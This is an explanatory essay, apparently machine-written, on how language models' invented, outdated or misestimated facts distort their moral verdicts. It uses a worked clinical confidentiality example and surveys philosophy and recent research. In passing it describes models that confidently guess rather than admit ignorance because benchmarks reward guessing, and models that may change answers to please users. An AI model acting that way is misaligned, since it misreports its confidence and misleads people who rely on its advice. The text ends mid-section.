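# How factual errors in language models lead to wrong moral conclusions

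## How a factual claim enters a moral verdict

A language model is a program that learns patterns from a large body of text and uses them to write new text. People ask these models moral questions, such as whether to report a colleague, whether a treatment is worth its risks, or whether a promise still binds after circumstances change. Galatolo, Rappuoli and colleagues observe in *Beyond Ethical Alignment* (2025) that people tend to project moral expertise onto the models and so increasingly turn to them for advice. The right answer usually depends on facts as well as values, but models invent facts, repeat outdated ones, and misjudge how likely things are. A model with unobjectionable values can therefore reach a bad moral conclusion and state it with full confidence.

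Researchers have mostly studied parts of this process separately. Some measure how often models get facts wrong, and others test moral judgement on cases where the experimenter supplies the facts. No published study appears to trace a model's own factual errors through to its moral conclusions. Connecting the two kinds of research requires an account of how facts bear on moral conclusions, most of which philosophers worked out long before language models existed.

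### Principle, fact and verdict

Here is a short argument. It is wrong to give a patient a drug that will do her more harm than good. This drug will do this patient more harm than good. So it is wrong to give it to her.

The first sentence of the argument is a moral principle, which states what matters or what one ought to do given the facts. The second is a factual premise, a claim about how the world is. The third is the verdict, a conclusion about what is right, wrong, permitted or required in the case. *Chapter 11 Summary*, a set of student notes on moral reasoning from Oxford University Press, gives the standard form of a moral argument as at least one general moral principle, at least one nonmoral claim, and a moral conclusion. The philosopher Philippa Foot (1958), in *Moral Arguments*, describes R. M. Hare's version, which treats moral reasoning as an ordinary syllogism. An "evaluative"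 major premise states that a kind of act is wrong, and a "descriptive" minor premise, such as "this is stealing", identifies the case as an act of that kind.

People rarely spell all this out. "Don't give her that, it will damage her kidneys" contains a fact and a verdict but no moral principle. The Oxford notes recommend treating such an argument as deductive and supplying whatever moral premise would make it valid. That is easy here, but harder when the fact is striking and the missing principle is contentious, because a listener can easily mistake the fact for the whole argument.

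The argument that a moral verdict needs a moral principle as well as facts goes back to the eighteenth-century Scottish philosopher David Hume, in *From Hume’s Treatise of Human Nature, Book III, Part I*. Hume noticed that writers on morals begin with claims about what is the case and then shift to claims about what ought to be. He wrote, "This change is imperceptible; but is, however, of the last consequence." He argued that an "ought" expresses a new relation, so the writer owes a reason for it, and he could not see how it might follow from premises that contain no "ought". Hume went on to locate vice in the observer's own feeling of disapproval, but one can accept the gap between "is" and "ought" without accepting that view.

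Logicians have since found arguments that appear to derive an "ought" from an "is". In Arthur Prior's famous example, "tea-drinking is common in England" entails that either tea-drinking is common in England or all New Zealanders ought to be shot. But as a review of Gillian Russell's recent book *Barriers to Entailment* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews explains, the content of the "ought" is irrelevant, because the inference would be just as valid with any other instruction in place of the shooting. Russell's *How to Prove Hume's Law* proves a precise version of the thesis that purely descriptive premises never entail normative conclusions. Hume's warning still applies to everyday moral reasoning.

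A well-formed moral argument can therefore go wrong in two places, which Hume called a "mistake of fact" and a "mistake of right". He illustrates a mistake of fact with a man who sees a fruit in the distance, wrongly supposes it delicious, and then chooses the wrong means of reaching it. Hume considers him "more to be lamented than blamed", since his errors are involuntary. Hume was asking about guilt, which is mostly irrelevant to a language model. A factual mistake still matters to the person who asked for advice, because it can make the advice bad even when the principle behind it is sound.

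The border between fact and principle is not perfectly sharp. Whether an act counts as stealing, for example, depends on who has a rightful claim to the goods, and that may be part of what the parties disagree about, even though "This is stealing" looks like a description. Some of a model's errors will likewise involve both fact and principle.

### Where the facts come in

Galatolo and colleagues break the process into finer steps, which helps show where a factual claim enters. They study "artificial moral assistants", which help a person deliberate but leave the decision to her. The user describes a quandary, *q*. The model lists the possible actions in response and assigns each action *α* a set of probable consequences, *F(α) = C*. It also turns each abstract value *v*, such as loyalty or fairness, into a precept for the situation, *ψ(q, v) = p*. Finally, it compares each consequence with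 each precept, scoring 1 if the consequence satisfies the precept and 0 if it contradicts it.

Facts enter mainly at *F*. "If she takes this drug, her kidneys will fail" is a prediction about the world, and its truth doesn't depend on anyone's values. If it is false, the conclusion will be wrong even if the comparison with the precept is flawless, and nothing in the later steps will reveal the error. Facts also enter through the description *q*. The model uses *q* to derive precepts as well, so a false detail about the situation could in principle change both what the model predicts and which precept it applies.

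The same authors built a benchmark, AMAeval, that tests two of the scheme's four steps: deriving precepts and checking consequences against them. They assumed that current models can already do the other two, listing actions and predicting consequences. OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini wrote the scenarios, including the consequences, and judges from a pool of eight people at graduate level or above marked the reasoning. When models had to write their own reasoning for the checking step, an automatic grader accepted 98% of what Google's Gemma 3 12B produced. That figure is uncertain because the grader was only 75% accurate on its own test set. Even if the figure were reliable, it would show only that the model reasons well from the consequences it is given, since the benchmark doesn't test whether the consequences a model predicts actually happen.

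In one scenario, Lucas is a doctor whose terminally ill patient wants help to die. The value of sanctity gives rise to a precept to uphold the sanctity of life, and assisting the patient contradicts it. If the diagnosis is mistaken and the patient would recover, assisting still contradicts that precept, which applies whatever the prognosis. But the prognosis matters a great deal under a precept to spare a dying person pointless suffering. So one needs to know the principle as well as the factual error to tell whether the error does any moral harm.

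### Invented, outdated and misestimated facts

A *hallucination* is a false or unsupported claim that a model presents as fact. For example, a model might cite a statute requiring doctors to report a certain kind of threat when no legislature ever passed one. An *outdated fact* is a claim that was correct or accepted when the training text was written but no longer holds. The model might cite a real reporting statute that parliament has since repealed. The remaining kind of error is a *misestimate*, in which the model gets the size or probability of a real risk or consequence wrong.

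These kinds of error overlap (an invented statistic is both a hallucination and a misestimate), but they are worth distinguishing because they have different causes and probably need different fixes. *Retrieval* means fetching documents and adding them to the model's input before it answers, which is an obvious thing to try when a model relies on a repealed statute. *Tool use* is broader and includes any call the model makes to an outside program, such as a search engine, a database or a calculator. A calculator may help with arithmetic errors, but it won't correct a false number that the model enters.

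Two more terms help describe misestimates. A *base rate* is how common something is in the relevant population, before considering evidence about a particular case. *Calibration* is the match between stated confidence and how often the claims made with that confidence are true. If a well-calibrated model attaches 80% confidence to a hundred claims, about eighty of them are correct. Calibration by itself is of limited use. If 1% of a clinic's patients are violent, a model that gives every patient a 1% risk of violence is perfectly calibrated, but its estimates can't distinguish one patient from another.

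*Uncertainty quantification* methods attach a measure of doubt to a model's claims or answers. A model can use this measure to *abstain*, which means declining to give a verdict, or giving only a conditional one, because the measured doubt about the facts is too high.

### A constructed example: breaking a confidence

The following case is constructed, and its numbers come from no study. A clinician has a patient who may be about to injure someone. She owes the patient confidentiality, a duty to keep what he has disclosed to herself. Her principle is that she may break the confidence if, and only if, the expected harm that she prevents exceeds the cost of the breach. Put the injury at 100 units of harm and the breach at 20, and assume that a warning always prevents the injury. If *p* is the probability that the patient is dangerous, she may warn when

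100 × *p* > 20, that is, when *p* > 0.20.

That 20% is the *decision threshold*, the probability above which the verdict under a given principle changes.

The clinic's warning test has a sensitivity of 90%, so it flags 90 of every 100 dangerous patients. Its specificity is also 90%, so it clears 90 of every 100 harmless ones. The base rate of dangerous patients is 1%. If this patient tests positive, how worried should she be?

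Imagine a thousand patients. Ten are dangerous, and the test flags nine of them. The other 990 are harmless, but the test wrongly flags a tenth of those, which makes 99. Of the 108 patients with a positive result, nine are dangerous:

*p* = 9 / (9 + 99) = 8.3%.

The expected harm is 8.3 units, the breach costs 20, and she should keep the confidence.

Now suppose that she asks a language model. If its answer ignores the base rate, it will give the risk as 90%, which is the share of dangerous patients who test positive rather than the share of patients with positive tests who are dangerous. (Researchers have to measure how often models make this sort of mistake.) At 90% the expected harm is 90 units, far more than enough to reverse the verdict. Another model might put the risk at 15%, nearly double the true figure, but this error would not change the verdict.

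| Estimated risk | Expected harm prevented | Cost of the breach | Verdict | Decisive error? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8.3% (correct) | 8.3 | 20 | Keep the confidence | No error |
| 90% (ignores the base rate) | 90 | 20 | Break the confidence | Yes |
| 15% | 15 | 20 | Keep the confidence | No |

A *decisive error* is a factual error that would change the verdict if it were corrected and the principle stayed the same. The 90% estimate is a decisive error, but the 15% estimate is not. This definition is about the argument, and only an experiment can show whether a model would revise its verdict once someone corrected the number.

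The size of an error is a poor guide to whether it is decisive. If the harm of the breach is 10 instead of 20, the threshold falls to 10%. The correct verdict is still to keep the confidence, but the 15% estimate is now above the threshold, so the same error changes the verdict. A small error in the base rate can also be decisive. With the original harm values, the risk after a positive test reaches 20% when the base rate is about 2.7%. Suppose the 1% figure came from an old survey and the true rate today is 3%. The risk is then nearly 22%, and a model that relies on the survey will recommend silence when the principle supports a warning.

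An outright fabrication, on the other hand, can be harmless. Suppose the patient actually tested negative, which puts his risk at about 0.1%. If the model invents a positive result but handles the base rate properly, it estimates the risk at 8.3% and still correctly advises silence. A count of hallucinations would include this serious error, but a count of wrong verdicts would not.

Errors can also cancel out. If warnings don't always work, a model might ignore the base rate and also wrongly believe that a warning prevents the injury only one time in five. It would multiply 90% by 20%, get 18 units of expected harm, and correctly advise silence. Correcting only its belief about warnings would lead it to advise a breach, which is the wrong verdict. The belief about warnings is therefore a decisive error, even though the model's original verdict was right. Giving a model one more true fact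 does not guarantee a better verdict.

Many moral rules have no threshold of this kind. In another constructed case, a clinician may pass a patient's records to the patient's employer if, and only if, the patient has consented. The verdict depends on one yes-or-no fact, so there is no near miss comparable to the 15% estimate. If the patient did not consent but the model reports that he did, the verdict changes from forbidden to permitted. The model could make this error without inventing anything if, for example, the patient signed a release in March and withdrew it in June, and the model has only the March document.

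A rule like this is simple to apply once the fact is known, which can hide how doubtful the fact is. The model may have good reason to think it 70% likely that consent is in place, and the rule as written doesn't cover that case. "Did he consent?" can also be partly a moral question, like "is this stealing?". For example, searching the records won't settle whether a heavily sedated man's signature counts as consent.

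### Wrong given the facts, unreasonable given the evidence

The 8.3% risk in the confidentiality example describes the clinician's evidence. The patient either is dangerous or isn't, so someone who knew everything would put the risk at 100% or zero. This raises the question of whether her verdict is wrong because of the truth about this patient or because of the evidence she had.

The standard example in this debate is also medical. Elinor Mason (2013), in *Objectivism and Prospectivism About Rightness*, quotes it from a 1991 paper by the philosopher Frank Jackson. Jill, a physician, is treating John for a minor but not trivial skin complaint. Drug A will very probably relieve it without quite curing it. One of drugs B and C will cure it completely and the other will kill him, but Jill has no way to tell which is which. The question is what she should do.

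Suppose B is in fact the cure. Objectivists hold that the right act is the one that would actually turn out best, so they think it is right for Jill to prescribe B. Almost everyone else strongly objects to that, including Jackson, who thought Jill clearly ought to prescribe A even though she knows A is not the best option. Most people who agree with him are prospectivists, who judge an act by what it would be rational to choose given the limits of what the agent can know.

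Holly Smith's *The "Prospective View" of Obligation* (2011) reproduces the philosopher Michael Zimmerman's figures for the case. A complete cure is worth 50, a partial cure 40, and death −100. Each of the two risky drugs has a 50% chance of curing John completely and a 50% chance of killing him, so its expected value is 0.5 × 50 + 0.5 × (−100) = −25. The safe drug is certain to produce a partial cure, so its expected value is 40.

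Mason reports that Fred Feldman considered a case with the same structure and still insisted that the right thing to do is whatever is objectively best. Smith objects that the argument for prospectivism proves too much. In her example, a doctor named Harry can leave a patient's tremor untreated or choose between two treatments. He knows the worst outcome of each option (a score of −30 for doing nothing, −110 and −160 for the treatments) but none of the probabilities. A reliable senior colleague tells him that doing nothing does not have the highest expected value. It still seems sensible for Harry to do nothing and avoid the risk of his patient losing a hand. If Jill's case refutes objectivism, Harry's ought to refute prospectivism by the same reasoning. Smith concludes that the argument is defective, but she does not endorse caution as the true theory of obligation.

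Researchers studying language models can use both standards, because each answers a different question worth asking. Mason, herself a prospectivist, allows that people use "ought" and "right" in more than one sense, depending on what interests them. If Jill later discovers that drug B was the cure, she can fairly conclude that it would have been the right one to prescribe, and John can just as fairly conclude that she was right to play safe.

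A verdict can be *wrong given the facts* or *unreasonable given the evidence available*, and either can happen without the other. Of the clinic's 108 positive patients, nine are dangerous. Keeping quiet about those nine is wrong given the facts but reasonable given the evidence, because silence about all 108 would cause 900 units of harm and warning about all of them would cause 2,160. A model that ignores the base rate and always recommends a breach will be right given the facts in those nine cases, but only by luck. Mason gives a similar example, in which a driver speeds through a junction at night. She would probably see any car that was coming but cannot be sure, and the road happens to be clear. If models were scored by the outcome for a single patient, then one time in twelve the model that always recommends a breach would rank above the better model that recommends silence.

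When the agent is a model, "the evidence available" should be judged by what a reasonable agent would believe in the circumstances. Mason prefers this standard for human agents, whose actual beliefs "could be crazy". It is also the better standard for models, because if the evidence were whatever a model believed, a model that hallucinated a fact and reasoned correctly from it would count as reasonable. A model's evidence includes the user's question and any documents in its input, but not facts the model has made up. It arguably also includes whatever the model could have looked up easily, since checking a fact is worth some effort when the verdict depends on it.

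### Wrong by a stated principle

All of this depends on the word "wrong", which philosophers have long disputed. Calling a model's verdict wrong seems to require knowing which verdict is right, and Galatolo and colleagues themselves hold that one cannot weigh an act's consequences without a background moral theory.

Judging the verdict by a principle that somebody has stated avoids this problem. The clinician's principle was that she may break a confidence when the expected harm prevented exceeds the harm done by breaking it. By that principle, a breach at a risk of 8.3% is wrong. Another clinician may hold that confidences must never be broken. By her principle a breach is wrong at any risk, so misestimating the risk could not change the verdict. A more fearful colleague may think that a 5% chance of serious injury justifies a breach, in which case the correct figure already supports a warning.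 All three can agree about what the test result means and whether a given model got it wrong, even if they disagree about confidentiality. Nobody has to prove any of their principles right before asking how the factual error affected the verdict.

The principle has to be specific enough to yield a verdict, including in how it handles risk. "Prevent serious harm" is too vague to settle the clinician's case. "Do what is best in expectation" is only one way to handle risk. Mason notes that guarding against the worst outcome may sometimes be more appropriate, for instance when the risks fall disproportionately on one person.

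This way of judging passes a verdict that follows correctly from true facts and a monstrous principle, because the verdict contains no factual error. Better facts will not always settle a moral dispute either, since, as Foot points out, people can agree completely in their beliefs but attach different attitudes to them.

A harder objection comes from particularism, the view that the relevant moral precepts vary with context, which Galatolo and colleagues adopt for their scheme. The definition of a decisive error keeps the principle fixed while the fact changes, which may not be possible if precepts depend on the details of a situation. If the clinician learns that her patient is fourteen years old, she may need a different rule, about what one owes to children, rather than the same rule applied to a different age. The reply is to fix a more general principle that includes this dependence,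 with one rule for adults and another for minors. That works when someone can list the relevant differences in advance, as a researcher can in an experiment. In an ordinary conversation, the user usually hasn't stated a principle, so whoever judges the model's answer has to reconstruct one, and different judges may reconstruct different principles.

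## Three explanations of why models reach wrong verdicts

If a model tells the clinician to break her patient's confidence because it estimates the risk at 90% instead of 8.3%, it has made a decisive error. Calling the error decisive doesn't explain why the model made it or what would have prevented it.

The *information view* is that models handle moral considerations well enough, and that correct facts would fix most of their wrong verdicts. The model in this case may weigh risk against confidentiality well but have had the wrong number, so that it would advise silence if given the right one. The *verdict-first view* is that the verdict often doesn't depend on the facts the model states, which serve as justification. The model might have recommended a warning whatever the number, because texts about dangerous patients tend to end in warnings, and produced the 90% to go with that advice.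 The *uncertainty view* is that the model may have had poor grounds for any number, and that its main fault was to treat a doubtful premise as settled.

The works that suggest these three explanations are mostly about other questions, such as what moral words mean, how to test a model for moral competence, and why models make things up. The explanations are not established schools of thought, and the works' authors would not necessarily accept them as stated here.

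### The information view

The philosopher Roderick Firth gave the idea behind the information view its best-known modern form in 1952. He argued that moral statements mean that an "ideal observer" would react in a certain way. *The Artificial Moral Advisor* (Giubilini and Savulescu, 2017) lists the six traits he gave this observer. It is omniscient about non-ethical facts and "omnipercipient", meaning that it can imagine and use all of those facts at the same time. It is also disinterested, dispassionate, consistent and otherwise normal.

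Firth could not let the observer know ethical facts, because defining "wrong" in terms of someone who already knows what is wrong would be circular. He also could not limit its knowledge to the morally relevant facts, because he would first have needed an account of what counts as moral. So the observer knows everything about the world but has no separate moral knowledge, and its reactions determine what is right.

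That theory of meaning doesn't explain where most moral mistakes come from. Giubilini and Savulescu come closer, though they were writing about people. In one of their examples, someone who cares about the environment wants to recycle an empty cup but doesn't know what it is made of or where the contents of the nearest bin end up. She throws it in the wrong bin and fails by her own standard, even though there is nothing wrong with her values. In a larger example, outbreaks of bubonic plague in Zaire and India in the 1990s led to military quarantines, while HIV, tuberculosis and malaria, which caused more illness and death, did not. Giubilini and Savulescu think this happened because people react more strongly to rare, sudden losses than to frequent small ones.

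Their remedy is software that learns the user's values, either directly from her or by inferring them from her answers to questions. It then gathers the relevant facts, estimates the consequences of each option, and ranks the options by how well they meet her criteria. The proposal assumes that sound values and good information will usually produce good advice. The information view applies the same assumption to a language model with tolerable values and poor information. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg (2021), in *How AI Can Aid Bioethics*, give this view some support by listing ignorance among the most common sources of error in moral judgement, although they also list confusion and bias.

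The view holds only if models are good at the moral part of the task. *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* (Zhu and Lazar, 2026) suggests that they are better at it than their scores on MoReBench indicate. MoReBench is a collection of moral dilemmas for which professional philosophers wrote scoring rubrics. On a sample of 100 cases, open-ended analyses by Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 scored only 68% to 72%. Zhu and Lazar thought it unfair to compare the models' essays with the philosophers' lists of considerations. When they asked the models to write rubrics too, these covered 84% to 89% of what the philosophers' rubrics contained.

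This is good evidence that models can name the considerations relevant to a case, but small models did about as well. Mistral 7B, whose open-ended answers scored 54%, wrote rubrics that covered 86%, more than Gemini 2.5 Pro's did. Either the considerations are easy to list or the automatic judge that compared the rubrics was lenient. Zhu and Lazar conclude that even small models have enough moral knowledge, but they accept that organising it into a sound answer takes a separate ability.

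They also do not claim that the remaining errors are factual. Each dilemma comes with its facts stated, so the scores show little about what happens when a model has to supply the facts itself. Most research in the area has the same limitation. *Beyond Verdicts* (Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar, 2026) surveyed 69 papers on the ethical competence of language models and found that the vast majority used pre-packaged scenarios that highlight whatever is morally relevant.

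More fundamentally, people who agree on all the facts can still disagree about what to do, as the clinician and her more fearful colleague do. If models likewise reach wrong verdicts even when they have the facts right, better information won't correct those verdicts.

Giubilini and Savulescu accept the point. Firth's observer gives everyone the same answer, but their advisor takes its principles from the user, so all its advice depends on those principles. They cite Richard Brandt, one of Firth's critics, who thought a relativist version of the theory would keep most of its attractions. People who hold the information view can make the same concession, because their claim is only that many errors are factual.

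How many is "many" is still an empirical question, and the concession also doesn't address the difference between having a fact and using it. Firth required his observer to be omnipercipient as well as omniscient because of this difference. Giubilini and Savulescu observe that people sometimes have the information they need but don't weigh it properly, for instance because fear of an outcome makes it seem more likely than it is. A model might likewise have the correct risk figure and give advice that ignores it. If this happens often, the problem is how models use information rather than a lack of it.

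### The verdict-first view

Psychologists have a well-known way of showing that people can reach a moral verdict first and look for supporting facts afterwards. The experimenter describes an act that is repellent but harmless, such as a family eating its pet dog after a car has killed it. Many people condemn the act and point to some harm, perhaps that the meat will make the family ill. When the experimenter explains that the story rules this out, they often give up the reason and keep the verdict. Jonathan Haidt, whose studies made the effect famous, called it moral dumbfounding. Researchers have since put stories of this kind to OpenAI's GPT-4o, o1-preview and GPT-5, in *Would ChatGPT Let Me Eat My Dead Dog?*

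A model could end up in a similar position without feeling disgust. Its training text contains many moral discussions in which a certain type of case goes with a certain type of conclusion, so it could reproduce the conclusion and fill in the sort of facts that usually accompany it. Even if a model writes its facts before its verdict, that does little to prove that the verdict was based on them, because the model may have selected the facts to suit a conclusion it was already likely to reach.

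A language model may imitate moral reasoning without understanding it. Haas, Bridgers and colleagues (2026), in a *Nature* paper on how to evaluate moral competence in language models, call the difficulty of ruling this out the *facsimile problem*. Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, explain it as the difficulty of telling whether a model is reasoning about a moral problem or reproducing patterns from its training data. The argument starts from Noam Chomsky's distinction in linguistics between competence, a speaker's underlying knowledge, and performance, her use of that knowledge on a particular occasion. Competence often explains performance well in people, but inferring competence from performance is much less reliable for a language model, because it may already have seen the question. UAB Reporter (2026), in an article about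 the *Nature* paper, notes that models have in effect memorised the experts' moral test questions and the commentary on the answers.

Suppose two models both tell the clinician to keep the confidence. One calculates the 8.3% risk and compares it with her 20% threshold. The other has learned not to overreact to a positive result, from textbook exercises in which a condition has a base rate of 1% and a test is 90% accurate. Their answers to her question don't distinguish them. If the base rate were 5% instead, 50 of a thousand patients would be dangerous, and the test would flag 45 of them along with 95 of the 950 harmless ones. The risk after a positive test would then be 45 / 140, or 32%, and the principle would support a warning. The model that calculates the risk would change its advice, while the other would still recommend silence.

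Haas and colleagues want evaluations of broadly this kind, with new and adversarial questions instead of familiar ones. One of their questions involves artificial insemination and a father who becomes his own half-brother, a case that presumably has no stock answer online. Joshua May, a philosopher and co-author, told UAB Reporter that a competent system "should be sensitive to morally relevant reasons". The tests would therefore vary many details of a scenario, both morally relevant and irrelevant, to find out which ones change the answer.

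The facsimile problem is about what existing tests can establish. Haas and colleagues don't claim that models' verdicts ignore the facts, so the verdict-first view goes further than they do. A model that reproduces patterns from its training texts can still respond to the facts. If those texts recommend a warning when the risk is high and silence when it is low, the verdicts of a model that reproduces them faithfully will also depend on the risk.

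The verdict-first view gets some support from how easily irrelevant changes can alter a model's answer. Haas and colleagues cite work in which models gave opposite answers to identical questions depending on whether the format was multiple choice or a brief open response. Libert, Prinzhorn and Henselmans (2026), in *Moral Competence Before Moral Content*, found that rewording a scenario while keeping every relevant fact constant could shift how often a model chose an action by up to 99 percentage points. Something other than the facts must cause such a shift. But a verdict that changes with the wording was not fixed in advance, so this evidence fits better with a looser version of the view, in which surface features of the question pull the model towards one familiar conclusion or another.

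Models are also good at defending what they have said. *Measuring AI Accountability Through Argumentation Analysis* (2026) put critical questions to models about their own arguments, and the models mostly held up, adding qualifications more often than they switched sides. Yet the same models failed the coherence tests of Libert and colleagues, so a model can defend a verdict without holding it consistently. When a model persuasively defends whichever answer it happened to produce, its defence is little evidence of why it produced that answer.

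Still, an explanation given after a verdict can state the real reasons for it. An experienced nurse may see at a glance that a patient is getting worse and only later, when a colleague asks, mention his breathing and skin colour. Those may well be what she reacted to. A model's explanation could be accurate in the same way, even if it came after the verdict.

The best reply is that a verdict depends on a fact if changing the fact would have changed the verdict, regardless of which came first. If the nurse would have raised the alarm even about a patient with normal breathing and colour, then the patient's breathing and colour weren't her grounds. Similarly, a model that recommends a warning at 90% and still recommends one at 8.3% did not base its advice on the 90%.

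Even that needs some care, because the model might have been applying the more fearful clinician's principle, on which a 5% risk is enough. In that case its verdict did depend on the risk, and would have changed if the risk had been 3%. An experimenter can deal with this by stating the principle in the question and testing several risk levels. Sometimes a verdict also has two grounds that are each sufficient, so removing one doesn't change the verdict even though the model was using both.

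A model can also fail a test because of how the test is designed. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) applies Chomsky's distinction between competence and performance to argue that a single success or failure doesn't settle whether a model has a capacity. For example, a basic model may be unable to answer a question about someone's false belief in the required format, even though the probabilities it assigns to the possible answers show that it has the relevant competence. Similarly, a model that keeps its verdict after a correction may have overlooked the correction, so the result should be repeated in several formats before concluding that facts don't affect the verdict.

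### The uncertainty view

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked the open-source model DeepSeek-V3 for the birthday of the first author, Adam Kalai, and told it to answer only if it knew. They tried three times and got three different dates, all wrong. Someone who saw only one of these answers might think the model knew the date. "I don't know" would have been a better answer, and Kalai and colleagues offer an explanation of why models so seldom give it.

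Some factual errors come from initial training, in which a model learns to match the distribution of a large body of text. Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model can't work out a birthday that it hasn't learned. Kalai and colleagues show that if 20% of the birthday facts in the training text appear there exactly once, we should expect the model to get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. They assume that the training text contains no errors, but real text does, which leads to more mistakes.

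Later training could in principle teach the model to admit ignorance. But according to Kalai and colleagues, developers judge models by tests that give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model that guesses whenever it is unsure will outscore an otherwise identical model that admits it, so developers who select for high scores will end up with models that guess. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular evaluations, and nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, gave partial credit, though its scoring guide suggested that an admission of ignorance might score lower than a passable answer containing invented claims. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) makes the same argument, and adds that training on human ratings can have a similar effect if the raters prefer confident answers.

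Kalai and colleagues propose to change the scoring. Each question would come with a confidence threshold, *t*, and an instruction to answer only above it. A right answer would earn 1 point, "I don't know" would earn 0, and a wrong answer would cost *t* / (1 − *t*) points. To see why this works, suppose a model's best answer has probability *p* of being right. Its expected score from answering is

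*p* × 1 − (1 − *p*) × *t* / (1 − *t*).

Answering beats "I don't know" when this is greater than zero, that is, when

*p* > (1 − *p*) × *t* / (1 − *t*).

Multiplying both sides by (1 − *t*) gives *p* − *pt* > *t* − *pt*. The *pt* terms cancel, leaving

*p* > *t*.

So the model does best by answering exactly when its confidence exceeds the threshold. With *t* at 0.9, the penalty for a wrong answer is 9 points. A model that is 80% sure should not answer, because its expected score would be 0.8 − 0.2 × 9 = −1 point. A model that is 95% sure should answer, because its expected score would be 0.95 − 0.05 × 9 = 0.5 points. With *t* at 0.75, the penalty is 3 points (the paper prints 2, but its formula gives 3). With *t* at zero, as in most current tests, there is no penalty, so the model should guess even if it has only a 1% chance of being right.

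Kalai and colleagues' argument concerns factual questions with an answer key, and they make no claim about moral verdicts. The uncertainty view extends their argument to the factual premises on which verdicts rest. A model that has learned to give a definite birthday may also give a definite estimate of the risk of violence, or account of what the law requires, and then reason from it as though it were established. If a verdict needs three independent premises and the model assigns each an 80% probability, the implied probability that all three are true is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 51%. Someone who reads only three flat assertions and a firm conclusion cannot tell that the argument is this uncertain.

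According to *Discerning What Matters* (Kilov, Hendy and colleagues, 2025), one of the main shortcomings of existing tests of moral reasoning is that they seldom check whether a model recognises when it needs more information. A scenario that includes all the relevant information can't show whether a model would notice if some were missing.

For a test, Kalai and colleagues accept somewhat arbitrary or even random values of the threshold *t*, because the test only checks whether the model respects the threshold it is given. They say the ideal penalty might reflect the real harm a mistake would do, but consider this impractical because the harm varies with the problem, the application and the users. Anyone who relies on a model for moral advice still has to decide how high *t* should be.

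The philosopher Richard Rudner argued in 1953, in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, that no such threshold is morally neutral. Evidence never proves a scientific hypothesis completely, so a scientist who accepts one has to decide that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it needs to be depends on how bad a mistake would be. Rudner compared a drug that may contain a lethal quantity of a toxic ingredient with a batch of belt buckles that may be defective. Evidence strong enough to accept the buckles as sound could be far too weak to declare the drug safe. A scientist who sets the standard of evidence is therefore making a value judgement about how serious a mistake would be.

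Kalai's rule gives the clinician's decision threshold if a warning counts as an answer and silence counts as "I don't know". Compared with silence, warning about a dangerous patient prevents 100 units of harm and causes 20, a gain of 80. Warning about a harmless patient loses 20. The loss is a quarter of the gain, and setting *t* / (1 − *t*) equal to 1/4 gives *t* = 0.20, her original threshold. The threshold expresses, as a probability, her view of how bad the two mistakes are relative to each other, so a model that supplies its own threshold also implicitly supplies part of the moral principle.

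Having the model report a probability and leave the rest to the user is better than having it give a bare recommendation, because the clinician can apply her own threshold to 8.3%. But this doesn't seem to keep values out entirely. Richard Jeffrey made a similar suggestion about scientists in 1956, that they need not accept hypotheses at all, only say how probable the evidence makes them. Rudner had already argued that reporting a probability also means accepting a claim about the evidence. To report 8.3%, somebody must have decided that the survey behind the base rate and the trial behind the test were good enough to use.

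The more serious objection to the uncertainty view is that people still have to act when they are in doubt. Answering "I don't know" on a quiz scores zero but does no harm. The clinician who gets that answer must still either warn or keep quiet, and doing nothing while she waits for better evidence amounts to keeping quiet. A model that declined every hard question would avoid all confident errors, but it would be of no use to her.

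Instead of abstaining outright, a model can signal uncertainty by hedging, leaving out doubtful details or asking questions, as Kalai and colleagues mention. It could tell the clinician that she should warn if the risk is above 20%, that it isn't sure of the clinic's base rate, and that a base rate above about 2.7% would change its advice. She would then know to check that rate. If every plausible base rate leaves the risk on the same side of the threshold, the model can give a firm verdict even though it is unsure of the rate.

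This works only if the model's confidence is some guide to the truth. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that models can pick up falsehoods from their training text, and a model may assign a popular falsehood as much confidence as anything else it has learned. It would then clear any confidence threshold and give the wrong verdict without signaling any doubt. How far models' confidence can be trusted has to be measured.

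### What each view predicts

Each of the three explanations could be right about some cases. A single model might lack a fact about a new statute, recommend a warning out of habit, and overstate its confidence in a survey. The explanations differ on what usually goes wrong and what is likely to help.

Correcting a false premise distinguishes the verdict-first view from the other two. If someone tells the model that the risk is 8.3%, and the principle stays the same, then under the information and uncertainty views the model will advise silence, while under the verdict-first view it will usually find another reason to warn. A change of verdict isn't conclusive, since the model may have taken the correction as a sign of what the user wants to hear. A control in which the user objects without supplying a new fact would help show whether the model is responding to the fact or to the user's apparent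 wishes.

Supplying sources helps less than correcting the premise, because the model still has to find the relevant fact and use it. On the information view, accurate sources should still correct most wrong verdicts. They may correct fewer than that because, as Kalai and colleagues point out, the usual scoring rewards a guess even when a search fails to settle the question, so a model with sources will still tend to guess.

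Having a model state its doubt is the intervention that best distinguishes the information view from the uncertainty view. A model that says it isn't sure of a base rate still doesn't know the base rate, so if the missing fact was the whole problem, saying so shouldn't make its verdicts more accurate. On the uncertainty view, saying so should at least stop the model from giving many of its wrong verdicts with confidence.

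| | A false premise is corrected | Sources are supplied | Doubt is stated |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Information view** | The verdict changes whenever the error was decisive | Most wrong verdicts disappear, provided the sources are accurate and relevant | Little improvement until someone finds the missing fact |
| **Verdict-first view** | The verdict usually stays and the justification changes | The citations improve more than the verdicts | The model adds a caveat to the same verdict |
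| **Uncertainty view** | The verdict changes, but the model treats its next doubtful premise as settled too | Verdicts improve where the sources settle the question; elsewhere the model still guesses | The model gives conditional verdicts or none where the doubt matters, and makes fewer confident errors |

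## How often invented and outdated facts enter the reasoning

The information view holds only if models get relevant facts wrong fairly often, since otherwise better facts would correct few verdicts. The uncertainty view depends on how often a model answers when it should instead express uncertainty. A model can improve on either measure without improving on the other.

### Wrong answers and admissions of ignorance

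Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, runs a benchmark called AA-Omniscience, with 6,000 expert-level questions in fields such as law, health and business. Models answer from memory. A model's index is the percentage of questions it gets right minus the percentage it gets wrong, and questions it declines to answer count as zero.

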